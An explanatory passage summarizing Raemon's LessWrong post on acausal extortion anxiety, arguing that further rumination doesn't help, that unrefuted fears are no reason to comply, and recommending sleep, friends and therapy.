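According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is frightened of acausal extortion about once a month. In the past, other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would reply with a special case they hadn't covered. Raemon came to think that no explanation would satisfy these people, because looking for one keeps the anxiety going.

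He also argues that thinking about acausal extortion doesn't help, whether or not such extortion could work. If it couldn't, worrying is a waste of time. If it could, it would depend on the target having a detailed idea of the threatener, so more thought would only make things worse. The argument leaves out the possibility that further thought would reveal some protection. But Bob can already protect himself by not responding, and more information wouldn't help him if he would refuse regardless of what he learned.

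One commenter objected that aiming to move on is a way of not taking the question seriously. The commenter still saw a good practical reason to stop, because many questions that would be important if anyone could do something about them are not worth pursuing while nobody knows how to make progress.

Some of the objections above are inconclusive, and people who remain worried about Roko's argument often say that all of them are. Even if that were true, the payment rule requires a positive reason to think that complying with an imagined threatener lowers the probability of harm by more than c/h, and the lack of a conclusive refutation isn't such a reason. The worried reader estimated that his response changed the probability of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. Another participant put the chance of the feared outcome at about one in 10 billion. Neither had any data,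 and a guess made while frightened is a poor basis for a decision.

Raemon suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends, and perhaps asking a friend to talk the problem through, but only once or twice. He also recommends a therapist, and a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. A commenter added that the therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon says he doesn't know what works best, because he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, aren't afraid of extortion and mostly get on with their lives.
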